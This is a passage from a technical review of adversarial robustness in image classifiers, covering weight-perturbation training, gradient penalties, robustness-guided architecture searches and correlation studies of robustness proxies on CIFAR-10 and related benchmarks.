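Methods that flatten the loss in the weights usually add to adversarial training instead of replacing it. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020) introduced the best-known one, AWP, which solves this problem:

min over w, max over v, of the average of L_adv(x, y) with weights w + v

The change v to each layer may be at most a small fraction of the length of that layer's weights, such as 0.5%. Each training step works like this:

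1. Run PGD on a batch of images with the current weights.
2. Move the weights one step in the direction that raises the loss on those adversarial images, within the limit.
3. Compute the usual weight update at this perturbed point.
4. Remove the perturbation v and keep the update.

AWP's extra step adds about 8% to training time. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, AWP raised the AutoAttack accuracy of a WideResNet with plain adversarial training from 52.60% to 54.04%. With four other versions of adversarial training, gains ranged from 0.5 to 3.1 points.

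AWP's gains are much larger when training runs to the end. Under 20 steps of PGD, the accuracy of an adversarially trained ResNet-18 peaked at 52.79% and fell to 44.44% by epoch 200. With AWP, the peak was 55.39%, and a version with a larger weight perturbation still had 54.73% at the end. The benefit was about ten points for the final network and less than three for the best one. *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* (2022) likewise attributes AWP's gain mainly to suppressing robust overfitting.

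A flatter loss does not always improve robust accuracy. Robust accuracy on test images equals robust accuracy on training images minus the robust generalization gap, and flatness mainly affects the gap. When the permitted weight change rose to 2%, the loss became flatter and the gap smaller, but robust accuracy fell on both training and test images. Random weight perturbations had the same problem, because they flattened the loss only when they were at least 60% as large as the weights, and at that size the network could no longer fit the training data well.

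Sharpness-aware minimisation applies the same weight perturbation to ordinary training. It searches for weights whose neighbours also have a low loss on unaltered images. This would improve robustness only if flatness in the weights carried over to the inputs. The evidence for that is thin, because Stutz and colleagues found a weak correlation for the ordinary loss, and the bound by Walter and colleagues applies only narrowly. Sharpness-aware minimisation is thus a doubtful substitute for adversarial training, even if it helps ordinary accuracy.

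### How a penalty can fall without adding robustness

The simplest way to shrink the loss gradient without improving robustness is to change the scale of the scores. In the one-input classifier with the loss log(1 + exp(−kx)), lowering k from 1 to 0.1 and raising it to 10 both shrink the gradient at x = 1 without moving the decision boundary. Raising k also lowers the ordinary loss, so both parts of the training objective improve while robustness stays the same. Misclassified training images counteract this because their gradients grow with k, but a large network may classify every training image correctly. If the penalty is on the Jacobian of the scores instead, raising k no longer reduces it, but lowering k still does. Only the ordinary loss limits how far k can fall, because it rises as correct scores shrink.

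Saturation of this kind occurs in real networks. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues attacked an ordinary ResNet-50 with ten-step PGD, and the attack failed on 0.25% of 10,000 ImageNet images. The mean ℓ1 gradient norm was 0.030 for those images and 3,021 for the rest. AutoAttack reduced the network's accuracy to zero, so none of those images was robust. PGD had failed on them because their gradients were too small to guide it.

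A network can also reduce a penalty without becoming robust. In robust networks, input gradients tend to be largest along the edges of objects, so the same team trained a Swin Transformer to have this property. When they aligned the gradient of a likely class's score with a map of the image's edges, AutoAttack accuracy at 4/255 rose from 0% to 35.02%, even though training did not limit the gradient's size. When they aligned only the gradient's absolute values, training reduced the penalty but produced no robustness. The gradient's magnitude matched the edge map, but its sign flipped rapidly from pixel to pixel. Chan and colleagues had earlier trained a CIFAR-10 network to have a Jacobian that resembles natural images. They reported 15.5% robust accuracy, which Croce and Hein reduced to 0.26%.

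If a penalty has to be estimated by a search, its effect depends on how good the search is. An LLR network trained with γ as its only penalty and one search step per update had 93.03% accuracy on unaltered images but 1.6% under MultiTargeted. With two steps, the figures were 90.46% and 44.5%. One-step LLR training minimised a poor estimate of γ, much as one-step adversarial training minimises a poor estimate of the adversarial loss. Adversarial training with either one or two steps gave 0% accuracy under MultiTargeted.

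### Useful penalties and valid measures

Adding a penalty changes one network but keeps its architecture and much else the same, while a ranking compares networks that may differ in all of these respects. Suppose that architecture A naturally produces scores about ten times as large as architecture B does, and that someone trains each with and without a Jacobian penalty. The figures here are invented to illustrate what could happen.

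| Network | Jacobian norm | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A, no penalty | 20 | 30% |
| A, with penalty | 10 | 45% |
| B, no penalty | 2 | 20% |
| B, with penalty | 1 | 35% |

The penalty adds 15 points of robust accuracy in both architectures, so it is useful. But ranking all four networks from smallest norm to largest gives a Kendall's tau of 0 with robust accuracy, and places the least robust network second and the most robust third.

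A proxy can also distinguish robust networks from ordinary ones yet fail as a training objective. The average gradient norm was 3,013 for an ordinary ResNet-50 with ReLU and 57 for an adversarially trained one. But training a ReLU ResNet-50 with a penalty on the gradient norm gave the 6.82% robust accuracy in the earlier table, because gradient descent could not reduce the penalty without ruining the classifier.

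Optimising a proxy can also make it less informative. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found that their two robust Swin Transformers had the same average ℓ2 gradient norm, 0.31, at unaltered images. The average size of the input Hessian was also nearly equal, at 0.79 with the gradient penalty and 0.75 with adversarial training. Yet the networks' robust accuracy differed by 4.5 points. Along the path of an attack, the gradient and the curvature grew faster in the penalised network. The team suspects that this network had overfitted to unaltered images, the only place where the penalty applied. The networks also differed at random points within the attack budget, where the average squared error of a linear approximation was more than twice as large in the penalised network.

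## Architecture searches guided by proxies or by adversarial loss

An architecture search uses a metric to choose a network's layers and the connections between them, whereas a training penalty changes the weights of a network whose layers are already fixed. After the search, researchers discard the weights and train the chosen architecture from scratch, usually with adversarial training. The metric therefore has to predict how robust an architecture will be after training that doesn't use the metric.

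### Differentiable search

Most of these searches build a network by stacking copies of a few small cells. A cell is a graph in which each edge applies one operation, such as a convolution, pooling, or a skip connection that passes its input on unchanged. Early searches evaluated every candidate separately and often took thousands of GPU-days, as Ou and colleagues note. DARTS, the method that most robust searches build on, puts all candidate operations on every edge at once. The output of an edge is their weighted average:

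Σ over o of a(o) · o(x), where a(o) = exp α(o) / Σ exp α(j)

The numbers α are the architecture parameters, and the network that contains every option is called a supernet. Because α varies continuously, gradient descent can adjust it:

1. Take a gradient step on the weights to lower the loss on half of the training images.
2. Take a gradient step on α to lower the loss on the other half.
3. Repeat both steps for a set number of epochs, such as 50.
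4. On each edge, keep the operation with the largest α.
5. Stack copies of the resulting cells into a larger network and train it from scratch.

A robust search changes the objective in step 2, typically to the ordinary loss plus γ times a robustness metric, where γ is a fixed number.

### What each search optimises

*Adversarially Robust Neural Architectures* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2020) introduced RACL, an architecture search that limits an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant. Each operation has its own constant: 1 for max pooling and skip connections, 0 for no connection, 1/√S for average pooling with stride S, and the spectral norm of the weights for a convolution. RACL averages these constants on each edge using the architecture parameters, sums over the edges that enter a node, and multiplies the results across nodes and cells. It treats the architecture parameters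 as random and requires the bound to stay below a target with 90% probability. Dividing the constraint's strength by ten lowered accuracy under ten-step PGD from 53.29% to 45.54%, and multiplying it by ten lowered accuracy to 51.23%. But RACL computes the constants for convolutions from supernet weights that are later discarded, so the final network may have a very different Lipschitz constant.

*AdvRush* (Mok and colleagues, 2021) penalises input curvature, which it estimates by comparing two nearby gradients. According to *Reinforced Compressive Neural Architecture Search for Versatile Adversarial Robustness* (2024), its premise is that a smooth input loss landscape indicates intrinsic robustness regardless of the training method.

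Hosseini, Yang and Xie (2020), in *DSRNA*, offer two versions of their search. One passes linear bounds through every operation, weights them by the architecture parameters and maximises the resulting certified lower bound. The other minimises the average of

(1/K) Σ over k of ‖J(x, k)‖_q

over a set of images, where K is the number of classes and J(x, k) is row k of the Jacobian. For an ℓ∞ attacker, q is 1. The certified version took 4 GPU-days on CIFAR-10 and the Jacobian version 0.4 to 1. Hosseini and colleagues call their own metrics direct and adversarial training indirect, the reverse of Ou's usage, because their search maximises an explicit robustness score.

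DSARA, the search by Ou and colleagues, uses the adversarial loss in its first two steps. For 20 epochs, it trains the weights and the architecture parameters α against seven-step PGD. For another ten, it optimizes for the ordinary loss as well. It chooses the c between 0 and 1 that minimizes the length of cθ₁ + (1 − c)θ₂, where θ₁ and θ₂ are the gradients of the ordinary and adversarial losses with respect to α. Unless this combined gradient is zero, a small enough step in the opposite direction lowers both losses.

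DSARA also lets the search use different cells near the input and near the output, whereas conventional searches repeat one main type of cell throughout the network. It keeps the number of channels constant at the second point where the image shrinks, instead of doubling it.

### Results on CIFAR-10

Architecture alone provides hardly any robustness. When Dong and colleagues trained RACL's architecture only on unaltered images, its accuracy under ten-step PGD was 1.93%, compared with 0.12% for DARTS. AdvRush reached 55.91% without adversarial training, but only under the one-step fast gradient sign method. In the supplement by Mok and colleagues, architectures with standard training classify almost no images correctly under PGD.

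Ou and colleagues therefore trained all architectures adversarially before attacking them with a perturbation budget of 8/255. The table omits ABanditNAS-10, which AutoAttack showed to be fragile. RobNet trains a supernet adversarially and then attacks candidate sub-networks using the shared weights, so a direct metric guides its search too.

| Search | Guiding metric | Parameters | Operations per image | Unaltered images | AutoAttack |
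|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSRNA | Certified bound or Jacobian norm | 2.0M | 336M | 80.93% | 44.87% |
| DARTS | Ordinary loss | 3.3M | 547M | 85.17% | 46.79% |
| P-DARTS | Ordinary loss | 3.4M | 551M | 85.37% | 48.52% |
| RobNet-free | Accuracy under attack | 5.6M | 800M | 85.00% | 48.56% |
| RACL | Lipschitz bound | 3.6M | 569M | 83.97% | 48.59% |
| AdvRush | Input curvature | 4.2M | 669M | 85.59% | 49.28% |
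| DSARA | Adversarial loss | 4.5M | 1,270M | 85.92% | 52.66% |

DSARA beats AdvRush by 3.4 points, but its network does 1.9 times as much computation per image. Apart from RobNet-free, the architectures rank in the same order by robust accuracy as by computation. Kendall's tau between the two measures is 0.81 with RobNet-free included, so operation count alone would have ranked these architectures well. Ou and colleagues also infer that computation affects robustness. A fairer comparison would equalise computation first, and *Reinforced Compressive Neural Architecture Search* adjusts the number of cells and channels to match the complexity of AdvRush and RACL.

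The results for RobNet-free and P-DARTS also make it harder to credit the metric. RobNet-free, found by direct search, scored slightly below RACL and AdvRush despite being a larger network. P-DARTS, whose search does not account for robustness, scored within 0.1 points of RACL.

DSRNA's low score calls for caution because Ou and colleagues measured 49.11%, while Hosseini and colleagues reported 60.22% under 20-step PGD for the certified version. The two teams tested different networks, as Hosseini's has 3.5 million parameters and Ou's has 2.0 million. The higher figure is also hard to accept as it stands. Hosseini's paper lists 97.42% accuracy on unaltered images for the same architecture, which is above the top entry on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, and its description of the final training does not mention adversarial examples.

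Their certified results are more informative. The average proven ℓ∞ radius on CIFAR-10 was 0.0049 with the certified search, 0.0048 with the Jacobian search and 0.0040 for the best competitor. The Jacobian search did not optimise certificates, so its gain is not simply a result of scoring well on its own objective. The radii are still modest, as the largest is about a sixth of the usual perturbation budget.

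### Comparing metrics in the same search space

To separate the effect of the metric from that of the new search space, Ou and colleagues ran DSARA with some parts removed. These are the results under 20-step PGD.

| Guiding metric | Search space | Second stage | Unaltered images | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input curvature (AdvRush) | Conventional | No | 85.59% | 52.76% |
| Adversarial loss | Conventional | No | 83.51% | 53.98% |
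| Adversarial loss | Conventional | Yes | 83.16% | 51.82% |
| Adversarial loss | DSARA | No | 85.23% | 53.99% |
| Adversarial loss | DSARA | Yes | 85.92% | 55.87% |

The top two rows give the cleanest comparison. Searching by adversarial loss instead of curvature raised accuracy under attack by 1.22 points and lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 2.08 points. The harmonic mean, a common way to combine the two accuracies, is nearly the same for both searches, at 65.6 for adversarial loss and 65.3 for curvature.

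Adding the second stage in the conventional space lowered robust accuracy by 2.16 points, to below AdvRush's. Whether the direct metric's search outperforms AdvRush in that space therefore depends on whether it includes the second stage. The full method leads AdvRush by 3.11 points, but its parts interact, so no single number gives the benefit of the metric. If one changes the metric first, then the search space, then adds the second stage, the steps contribute 1.22, 0.01 and 1.88 points. If one switches to the full two-stage search first, that step lowers accuracy by 0.94 points and the new search space then adds 4.05.

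The table gives one figure per setting, with no repeated runs. Ou and colleagues also report their method's best result, and they kept an architecture from before "testing performance" declined in the second stage. If "testing performance" means accuracy on the test images, this choice favours DSARA.

The choice of attack adds further uncertainty. Switching from 20-step PGD to AutoAttack lowered accuracy by 2.8 to 4.2 points for the seven architectures in the AutoAttack table. That 1.4-point difference could reverse a lead of 1.22 points, and the ablation has no AutoAttack results.

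Mok and colleagues obtained the opposite result from a similar comparison. A version of DARTS that they call "PGD Search" had 46.87% accuracy under 20-step PGD, compared with 52.03% for DARTS and 53.07% for AdvRush. However, the method that Ou and colleagues describe as DARTS with adversarial training in the search reached 53.98%. Search settings may account for much of this difference, since Ou's search used a perturbation budget of 2/255, a quarter of the budget in the final training.

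### Differences between laboratories

Ou and colleagues report two scores for RACL under 20-step PGD, 52.13% in the main comparison and 49.34% in the ablation. The lower score and the accuracy on unaltered images next to it match those published by Dong and colleagues, so Ou and colleagues probably copied it. The search by adversarial loss in the conventional space leads RACL by 4.64 points using the lower score and by 1.85 using the higher one.

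Results for other architectures also vary between papers. All of these figures are for adversarially trained networks under 20-step PGD. Mok and colleagues' figures come from a test with a weight decay of 0.0005, while Ou's tests used 0.0001.

| Architecture | Dong and colleagues | Ou and colleagues | Mok and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 45.60% | 45.86% | 47.06% |
| DARTS | 44.91% | 50.45% | 53.14% |
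| P-DARTS | not tested | 51.32% | 50.07% |
| RobNet-free | not tested | 52.09% | 50.38% |
| RACL | 49.34% | 52.13% | 52.75% |
| AdvRush | not tested | 52.76% | 54.61% |

RACL leads DARTS by 4.4 points in its own paper and by 1.7 points in Ou's tests, but trails it by 0.4 points in Mok's. The order of DARTS and P-DARTS also reverses. AdvRush gained 1.5 points over its 53.07% in the other test by Mok and colleagues, more than the 1.22 points that separate the two metrics in the ablation. Mok and colleagues present the weight-decay test as evidence that AdvRush does not depend on the training settings. AdvRush still ranks first, but the order of the architectures below it changes.

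### The case against indirect metrics

Besides their own results, Ou and colleagues cite two earlier papers as experimental evidence that indirect metrics cannot measure robustness accurately. But one of these, by Zhao and colleagues on paths between networks, found that adversarial loss rises and falls with input curvature. This supports curvature as a proxy, at least among networks that share an architecture.

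The other is *Parseval Networks*, whose subtitle is "Improving Robustness to Adversarial Examples". Dong and colleagues cite it for nearly the opposite point, that constraining the Lipschitz constant helps networks withstand attacks. Liang and Huang's finding that layer norms fail to identify adversarially trained networks is better evidence against proxies, but it concerns trained weights, not the choice of architecture.

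Two members of the DSARA team later co-wrote *Towards Accurate and Robust Architectures via Neural Architecture Search* (Ou, Feng and Sun, 2024), which no longer makes this argument and states that other robustness metrics can replace the adversarial loss in its objective. The paper reports the same CIFAR-10 results as the DSARA paper, to two decimal places, but describes a different search, which lasts 50 epochs, uses a budget of 8/255 and optimises both losses from the start, so it is unclear which procedure produced the 52.66% network.

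### A proxy that needs no training

The same group then developed an indirect metric of its own. Feng, Ou and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Cost Proxy for Adversarial Robustness Evaluation*, score an architecture from its random initial weights, before any training:

score = −exp(tΘ) × ‖∇L(x + hz, y) − ∇L(x, y)‖₂ / h

In the first factor, Θ measures how similarly the network's outputs for different images respond to changes in the weights. For each pair of images in a sample of 25, the method computes the dot product of the outputs' gradients with respect to 50 weights in a layer. Θ is the average over all pairs and 11 layers. The second factor is the finite-difference estimate of input curvature that AdvRush uses. The constant t, set to 5 million, balances the two factors. A higher score is meant to indicate more robustness.

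The formula starts from a result about extremely wide networks. Their squared error after training time t is at most exp(−λt) times the initial error, where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix of these dot products, called the neural tangent kernel. Applied to adversarial examples, this would bound the adversarial error after training. Feng and colleagues avoid generating adversarial examples by making three substitutions:

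- Input curvature replaces the initial error on adversarial examples.
- The eigenvalue for unaltered images, with its sign reversed, replaces the eigenvalue for adversarial ones.
- The average Θ replaces the smallest eigenvalue.

After these substitutions, the score is no longer a bound. The change of sign is based on an observed negative relationship between the eigenvalue and robust accuracy. The proof offered for it turns an inequality into an equation by adding an adjustable margin, which does not show that the two eigenvalues move in opposite directions. Feng and colleagues justify using curvature by citing the alignment between gradient and top eigenvector that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured, but those measurements came from trained networks. The experiments support the proxy better than these arguments do.

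Feng and colleagues drew 1,000 random architectures from the DARTS search space, scored each one and adversarially trained the one with the highest score. Scoring took 0.017 GPU-days, or about 25 minutes. The chosen network had 49.97% accuracy under AutoAttack. This is higher than the accuracy Ou and colleagues measured for AdvRush, and close to the 50.04% Mok and colleagues reported for AdvRush. The network uses 556 million operations per image, fewer than AdvRush or RACL, so extra computation does not explain the result. The comparison omits DSARA, which had 52.66%.

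Feng and colleagues also compared the proxy with a more direct method in the same search space. They adversarially trained a supernet, used its shared weights to evaluate randomly sampled architectures, and trained the best one from scratch.

| Method of choosing | Search cost | Unaltered images | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared weights after adversarial training | 8.5 GPU-days | 84.34% | 50.79% |
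| Score from untrained weights | 0.017 GPU-days | 83.67% | 52.00% |

The search guided by the proxy found an architecture that was 1.21 points more accurate under attack than the one found with the direct metric, and it used one five-hundredth of the compute. In the ablation by Ou and colleagues, the direct metric led to the more robust architecture, by 1.22 points. In both comparisons, the architecture that did better under attack did worse on unaltered images.

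Curvature seems to contribute to the proxy's success. When Feng and colleagues searched with an existing proxy based on the kernel alone, with its sign reversed, the resulting network had 49.07% accuracy under PGD, almost three percentage points lower than the one found with the full score.

Accuracy under 20-step PGD varied little between searches with the proxy, but there were only two searches. It averaged 51.98%, with a standard deviation of 0.02 points, compared with 0.89 points for NASWOT, another score that needs no training. The network in the main comparison reached 52.75%, well above the results of both proxy searches. Feng and colleagues say that reporting the best architecture is a convention in this field.

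The chosen architecture performed unevenly on other datasets. On CIFAR-100, its accuracy under AutoAttack was 29.95%, compared with 25.20% for DSRNA and 22.92% for RACL. On Tiny ImageNet, it had the highest accuracy under the one-step attack, 32.81%, but only 15.72% under 20-step PGD. DSRNA's accuracy fell only from 28.52% to 24.32% between the same two attacks, although it had the lowest AutoAttack accuracy of the seven searched architectures in the CIFAR-10 table. A ranking of architectures on one dataset therefore does not reliably predict their ranking on another, whichever metric is used.

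### The value of a direct metric during a search

The adversarial loss in these searches directly measures only the supernet's robustness. It is a proxy for the robustness of the final network, which has one operation per edge instead of a mixture, more cells and entirely new weights. This proxy failed when Ou and colleagues used only the second stage of their search. The validation loss fell smoothly, but the resulting architecture performed poorly after retraining.

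When a search has many candidates, a proxy's speed can matter more than its accuracy. Suppose that scores and true robustness both follow normal distributions. The best-scoring of n architectures is then expected to be r × E(n) standard deviations more robust than the average one, where r is the correlation between score and robustness, and E(n) is the expected maximum of n standard normal variables, about 1.54 for 10 candidates and 3.24 for 1,000. A fast proxy with a correlation of 0.45, applied to 1,000 candidates, would gain 1.46 standard deviations, slightly more than the 1.39 from a slower measurement with a correlation of 0.9 applied to only 10.

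This calculation overstates the proxy's usefulness if the proxy's errors are systematic, because the highest scores may then go to the architectures with the largest errors. Feng and colleagues found such an error. Most of their 100 top-scoring architectures had no skip connections in the main cell, although networks without them can be hard to train. A score computed from initial weights does not measure that difficulty.

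A sensible search could use the score computed on untrained networks to shortlist architectures, then adversarially train each one and attack the trained networks with AutoAttack. Measuring adversarial loss on a supernet's shared weights is harder to justify, since it takes hundreds of times as much compute as that score and has not reliably selected better architectures.

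## Correlation studies across many trained networks

Correlation studies compute proxies and robust accuracy on many networks and check whether both rank the networks in the same order. *Fantastic Robustness Measures* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023) covers 1,344 networks with different architectures and training. In that study, the indirect metrics that best tracked robust accuracy in the expected direction could all only be computed by running an attack. The input gradient norm and the product of the layers' spectral norms did little better than chance.

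### Kendall's tau and Simpson's paradox

Kendall's tau compares two orders one pair of networks at a time. A pair agrees if both measures put the same network ahead:

τ = (pairs that agree − pairs that disagree) / number of pairs

If there are no ties, the share of pairs that agree is (1 + τ)/2, so 70% of pairs agree when τ is 0.4, and half agree, as expected by chance, when τ is 0. When a low value of a proxy should indicate robustness, as with a Lipschitz constant, a good proxy has a negative τ with robust accuracy.

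The study's code page, *Improve and Evaluate Robustness*, lists accuracy under ten-step PGD and under AutoAttack for the same networks. TRADES and MART are variants of adversarial training. TRADES penalises differences between the predictions for an image and its attacked version, and MART adds a term for probability margins. These are the results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with PGD accuracy first.

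| Training method | No additions | With AWP | With AWP and extra images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 52.73% / 48.67% | 55.52% / 50.80% | 56.52% / 51.14% |
| TRADES | 53.47% / 49.45% | 55.91% / 51.62% | 55.51% / 51.08% |
| MART | 54.73% / 47.51% | 57.64% / 50.03% | 57.93% / 50.28% |

Among the three networks without additions, MART ranks first under PGD, followed by TRADES and then adversarial training. Under AutoAttack, TRADES ranks first, followed by adversarial training and then MART. TRADES is ahead of adversarial training in both rankings, but the order of the other two pairs is reversed, so Kendall's tau is (1 − 2)/3, or −0.33. The rankings are the same for the two larger architectures on the page.

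Within each row of the table, PGD and AutoAttack rank the three networks identically, so tau is 1. Across all nine networks, 24 pairs agree and 12 disagree, and tau falls to 0.33. Switching from PGD to AutoAttack lowers the MART networks' scores by more than seven points and the others' by four to five and a half, so PGD ranks MART too high. This is a mild case of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds within every group disappears or reverses in the combined data. A measure that ranks networks well within each training method can therefore rank them badly across methods.

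Tau also depends on how much the networks differ. The page lists 26 networks across three architectures, leaving out one whose training evidently failed. Across all 26, tau between PGD and AutoAttack is 0.70. The larger architectures are several points more robust, so many pairs are easy to order. Adding very different networks to a comparison raises tau without making a measure better at separating similar ones.

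### How the 1,344 networks differ

Kim and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 for every combination of eight choices:

- the architecture, which was a ResNet-18 or one of two WideResNets
- the training method, which was ordinary training, adversarial training, TRADES or MART
- one or ten attack steps during training
- AWP or a standard optimiser
- a batch size of 32, 64, 128 or 256
- random crops and flips of the images, or none
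- extra training images, or none
- early stopping, or a full 200 epochs

The number of attack steps doesn't affect ordinary training, so the total of 1,344 networks implies that 192 of them, one in seven, had no adversarial training.

The team measured robust accuracy with ten-step PGD at a budget of 8/255, because AutoAttack would have taken at least a year on six GPUs. For every measure that depends on images, they used images from the training set, because theories of generalization are meant to predict performance on new data from training data alone.

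They compared the measures with two targets, test robust accuracy and the robust generalization gap. Most people want to know a network's test robust accuracy. The gap is robust accuracy on training images minus robust accuracy on test images. A small gap does not mean that a network is robust, because a network that fails on every attacked image in both sets has a gap of zero.

| Measure | Tau with test robust accuracy | Tau with the gap |
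|---|---|---|
| Adversarial cross-entropy | −0.58 | −0.78 |
| Change in predicted probabilities under attack | −0.45 | −0.45 |
| Average-case flatness | −0.42 | −0.36 |
| Local Lipschitzness | −0.40 | −0.23 |
| Input gradient norm | −0.17 | −0.42 |
| Product of spectral norms | −0.15 | −0.13 |
| Number of parameters | 0.02 | −0.03 |
| Cross-entropy on unaltered images | 0.14 | −0.23 |
| Worst-case sharpness on unaltered images | 0.18 | −0.07 |
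| Boundary thickness | 0.32 | −0.02 |

Stutz and colleagues' measure of average-case flatness is lower when the loss is flatter. Boundary thickness is roughly the distance, along the path to an adversarial example, over which the network goes from a confident prediction to the decision boundary.

### Measures that track robust accuracy

Adversarial cross-entropy on the training images correctly predicts which of two networks has higher test robust accuracy in 79% of pairs. The figure is about 70% for average-case flatness and local Lipschitzness, and just under 60% for the input gradient norm and the product of spectral norms.

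Local Lipschitzness here is not a proved bound. For each training image x, the team used PGD to search for the input x* within the budget that maximises

‖s(x) − s(x*)‖₁ / ‖x − x*‖∞

and then averaged the results. Average-case flatness and the change in predicted probabilities also rely on PGD, so none of the three saves computation over attacking the network. A weakness in PGD can affect both the proxy and the robust accuracy it should predict.

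The input gradient norm and the product of spectral norms can be computed without running an attack. The gradient norm may be at a slight disadvantage in this study because the team used the ℓ2 norm, while the attacker was limited in ℓ∞, for which the first-order estimate uses the ℓ1 norm. The result for spectral norms fits Liang and Huang's finding that layer norms do not identify adversarially trained networks. Comparing only networks of the same architecture did not help, as tau then averaged −0.06.

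Some attack-free measures correlated more strongly with robustness, but in an unexpected direction. Kim and colleagues measured the tenth percentile of the probability margins on unaltered training images and found that networks with smaller margins tended to be more robust, with a tau of 0.44 between the inverse of the squared margin and robustness. This is probably because ordinary training produces large margins on unaltered images but leaves the network fragile. Choosing the network with the larger margin as the more robust one would have been wrong in about 72% of pairs.

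A flatness measure had one of the highest correlations, 0.61, mainly because it separates robust networks from fragile ones. This separation has little to do with flatness. The measure is 1/σ, where σ is the largest amount of random noise in the weights that raises the error on attacked training images by less than ten percentage points. If a fragile network already misclassifies nearly all of these images, no amount of noise can raise its error by ten points, so σ is huge and the measure is close to zero. Fragile networks had values below 5, and robust networks had values above 5. A short attack would separate the two groups equally well. When the team compared only networks with the same training method, the measure's tau with robust accuracy averaged 0.29 and varied widely between methods.

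### The robust generalization gap

Networks with lower adversarial cross-entropy on training images tend to have higher robust accuracy on test images, but also a larger gap between training and test robust accuracy. The gap grows because test accuracy rises more slowly than training accuracy as a network fits its training images. Some of the networks classified every attacked training image correctly, but none exceeded 65% on attacked test images, so the gap for those networks was at least 35 percentage points.

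Adversarial cross-entropy on training images correlates strongly with the gap partly because it nearly measures training robust accuracy, one of the two numbers used to calculate the gap. This makes the gap easier to predict than robustness, so predicting it well is weaker evidence that a proxy works.

Networks with larger input gradients tended to have smaller gaps (tau = −0.42), and the correlation strengthened to −0.63 after excluding fragile networks, those with adversarial cross-entropy above 1.5. One reason may be that overfitted networks assign probabilities near 1 to their training labels, which shrinks the gradient of the loss. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the correlation was still −0.35 among networks with nearly equal adversarial cross-entropy, stronger than for any other measure. Kim and colleagues warn against concluding that a lower gradient norm is better.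 The finding is compatible with experiments in which gradient penalties made networks more robust, because those experiments measured robust accuracy and this correlation concerns the gap.

For most flatness measures, the correlation with the gap was near zero or negative, and a negative correlation means that sharper networks had smaller gaps. This does not directly conflict with the strong correlation that Stutz and colleagues found, because they compared only adversarially trained networks and tried to predict adversarial loss on test images rather than the gap.

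A correlation found in a narrow set of networks may not hold in a broader one, as happened with boundary thickness. The paper that introduced the measure reported that networks with thicker boundaries have smaller gaps. Kim and colleagues confirmed this for plain adversarial training, the only method used in the original paper, but when they included networks trained with TRADES, MART and ordinary training, the correlation was −0.02.

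Differences in architecture also obscure the correlation between weight norms and the gap. The logarithm of the product of the layers' squared Frobenius norms ranges from about 50 to 100 for the ResNet-18 and from about 140 to 200 for the smaller WideResNet. Its tau with the gap is 0.18 across all networks, but averages 0.37 when computed within a single architecture.

### Averages over training choices

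To separate such effects, one can vary a single training choice while holding the other seven fixed, compute tau within each small group of networks, and average the results. Kim and colleagues found that tau varied widely between groups. When only the number of attack steps varied, for example, tau between adversarial cross-entropy and test robust accuracy averaged −0.89 with a standard deviation of 0.46. Some of this spread arises because each of these groups contains only two networks, so tau can only be 1 or −1.

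The researchers preferred to fix one choice and vary the other seven, which gives larger groups. Fixing the training method barely changed the average correlations of local Lipschitzness (−0.45) and average-case flatness (−0.42) with test robust accuracy. Fixing the number of attack steps weakened the average correlation for adversarial cross-entropy to −0.41, with a standard deviation of 0.43, so the correlation must be much stronger for one number of steps than for the other.

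An average can hide failures, so *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) judged each measure by its worst result, arguing that a theory is only as strong as its weakest part. The study covered ordinary generalization, without attacks, using 24 measures and more than 1.6 million pairs of experiments. Some measures did well on average, but every one always predicted the wrong direction for at least one change to the training set-up, so none did better than chance by this standard. Nobody has shown that robustness measures would pass the same test, and the standard deviations in the study of 1,344 networks make it unlikely that they would.

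### Adversarial loss on training images as a predictor

Kim and colleagues also fitted linear regressions to the networks with an adversarial cross-entropy of at most 1.5. R², the share of the variance that a regression explains, ranged from 0.86 to 0.91 for the gap but only from 0.04 to 0.48 for test robust accuracy.

| Measure in the regression | R² |
|---|---|
| Tolerance to weight noise on attacked images (1/σ) | 0.48 |
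| Scale-invariant sharpness on unaltered images | 0.41 |
| Local Lipschitzness | 0.16 |
| Product of spectral norms | 0.14 |
| Average-case flatness | 0.12 |
| Input gradient norm | 0.09 |
| Inverse margin on attacked images | 0.04 |

For the gap, the paper's regression formula combines adversarial cross-entropy with one further measure. The paper gives no formula for robust accuracy, but it lists the same measures, again without a separate entry for adversarial cross-entropy, so those regressions probably have the same design. If they do, adversarial cross-entropy alone explains at most 4% of the variance in test robust accuracy among these networks, because adding a measure to a least-squares fit cannot lower R². If each regression instead contains only the listed measure, the results give no figure for adversarial cross-entropy.

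The value can be that low despite a tau of −0.58 because the tau covers all 1,344 networks, including the fragile ones, which are easy to identify. The relationship is also nonlinear among the more robust networks, with test robust accuracy highest where adversarial cross-entropy on training images was between 0.5 and 1.0. Networks above that range underfit their training images, and those below it overfit.

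Adversarial loss is a direct metric only for the images on which it is measured. On training images, it measures how well the network has fitted those images and is only a proxy for robustness on new ones. Attacking held-out images instead removes this source of error and takes no more computation per image.

### Checks on RobustBench networks

The team repeated the analysis on more than 100 RobustBench networks for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. These networks are more varied than the original three architectures and include transformers and networks trained on synthetic images. Adversarial cross-entropy, the probability margins and the input gradient norm all still had a correlation of at least 0.25 in absolute value on every dataset. However, these were again correlations with the gap, so they do not support using any of these measures to rank networks by robust accuracy.

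Architecture affected these correlations too. The path norm, computed by squaring every weight, feeding in an image of all ones and summing the network's outputs, had a tau of only 0.09 with the gap on CIFAR-100. Among networks with the same architecture, the tau averaged 0.55.

For 30 of the CIFAR-10 networks, Kim and colleagues measured the gap with both PGD and AutoAttack. The two gaps were almost linearly related, with two exceptions. But similar gaps do not guarantee similar rankings by robust accuracy. If PGD overestimates a network's accuracy by seven points on both training and test images, the gap stays the same while the network's rank may change, as happens to MART in the ResNet-18 results.

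### Architectures without adversarial training

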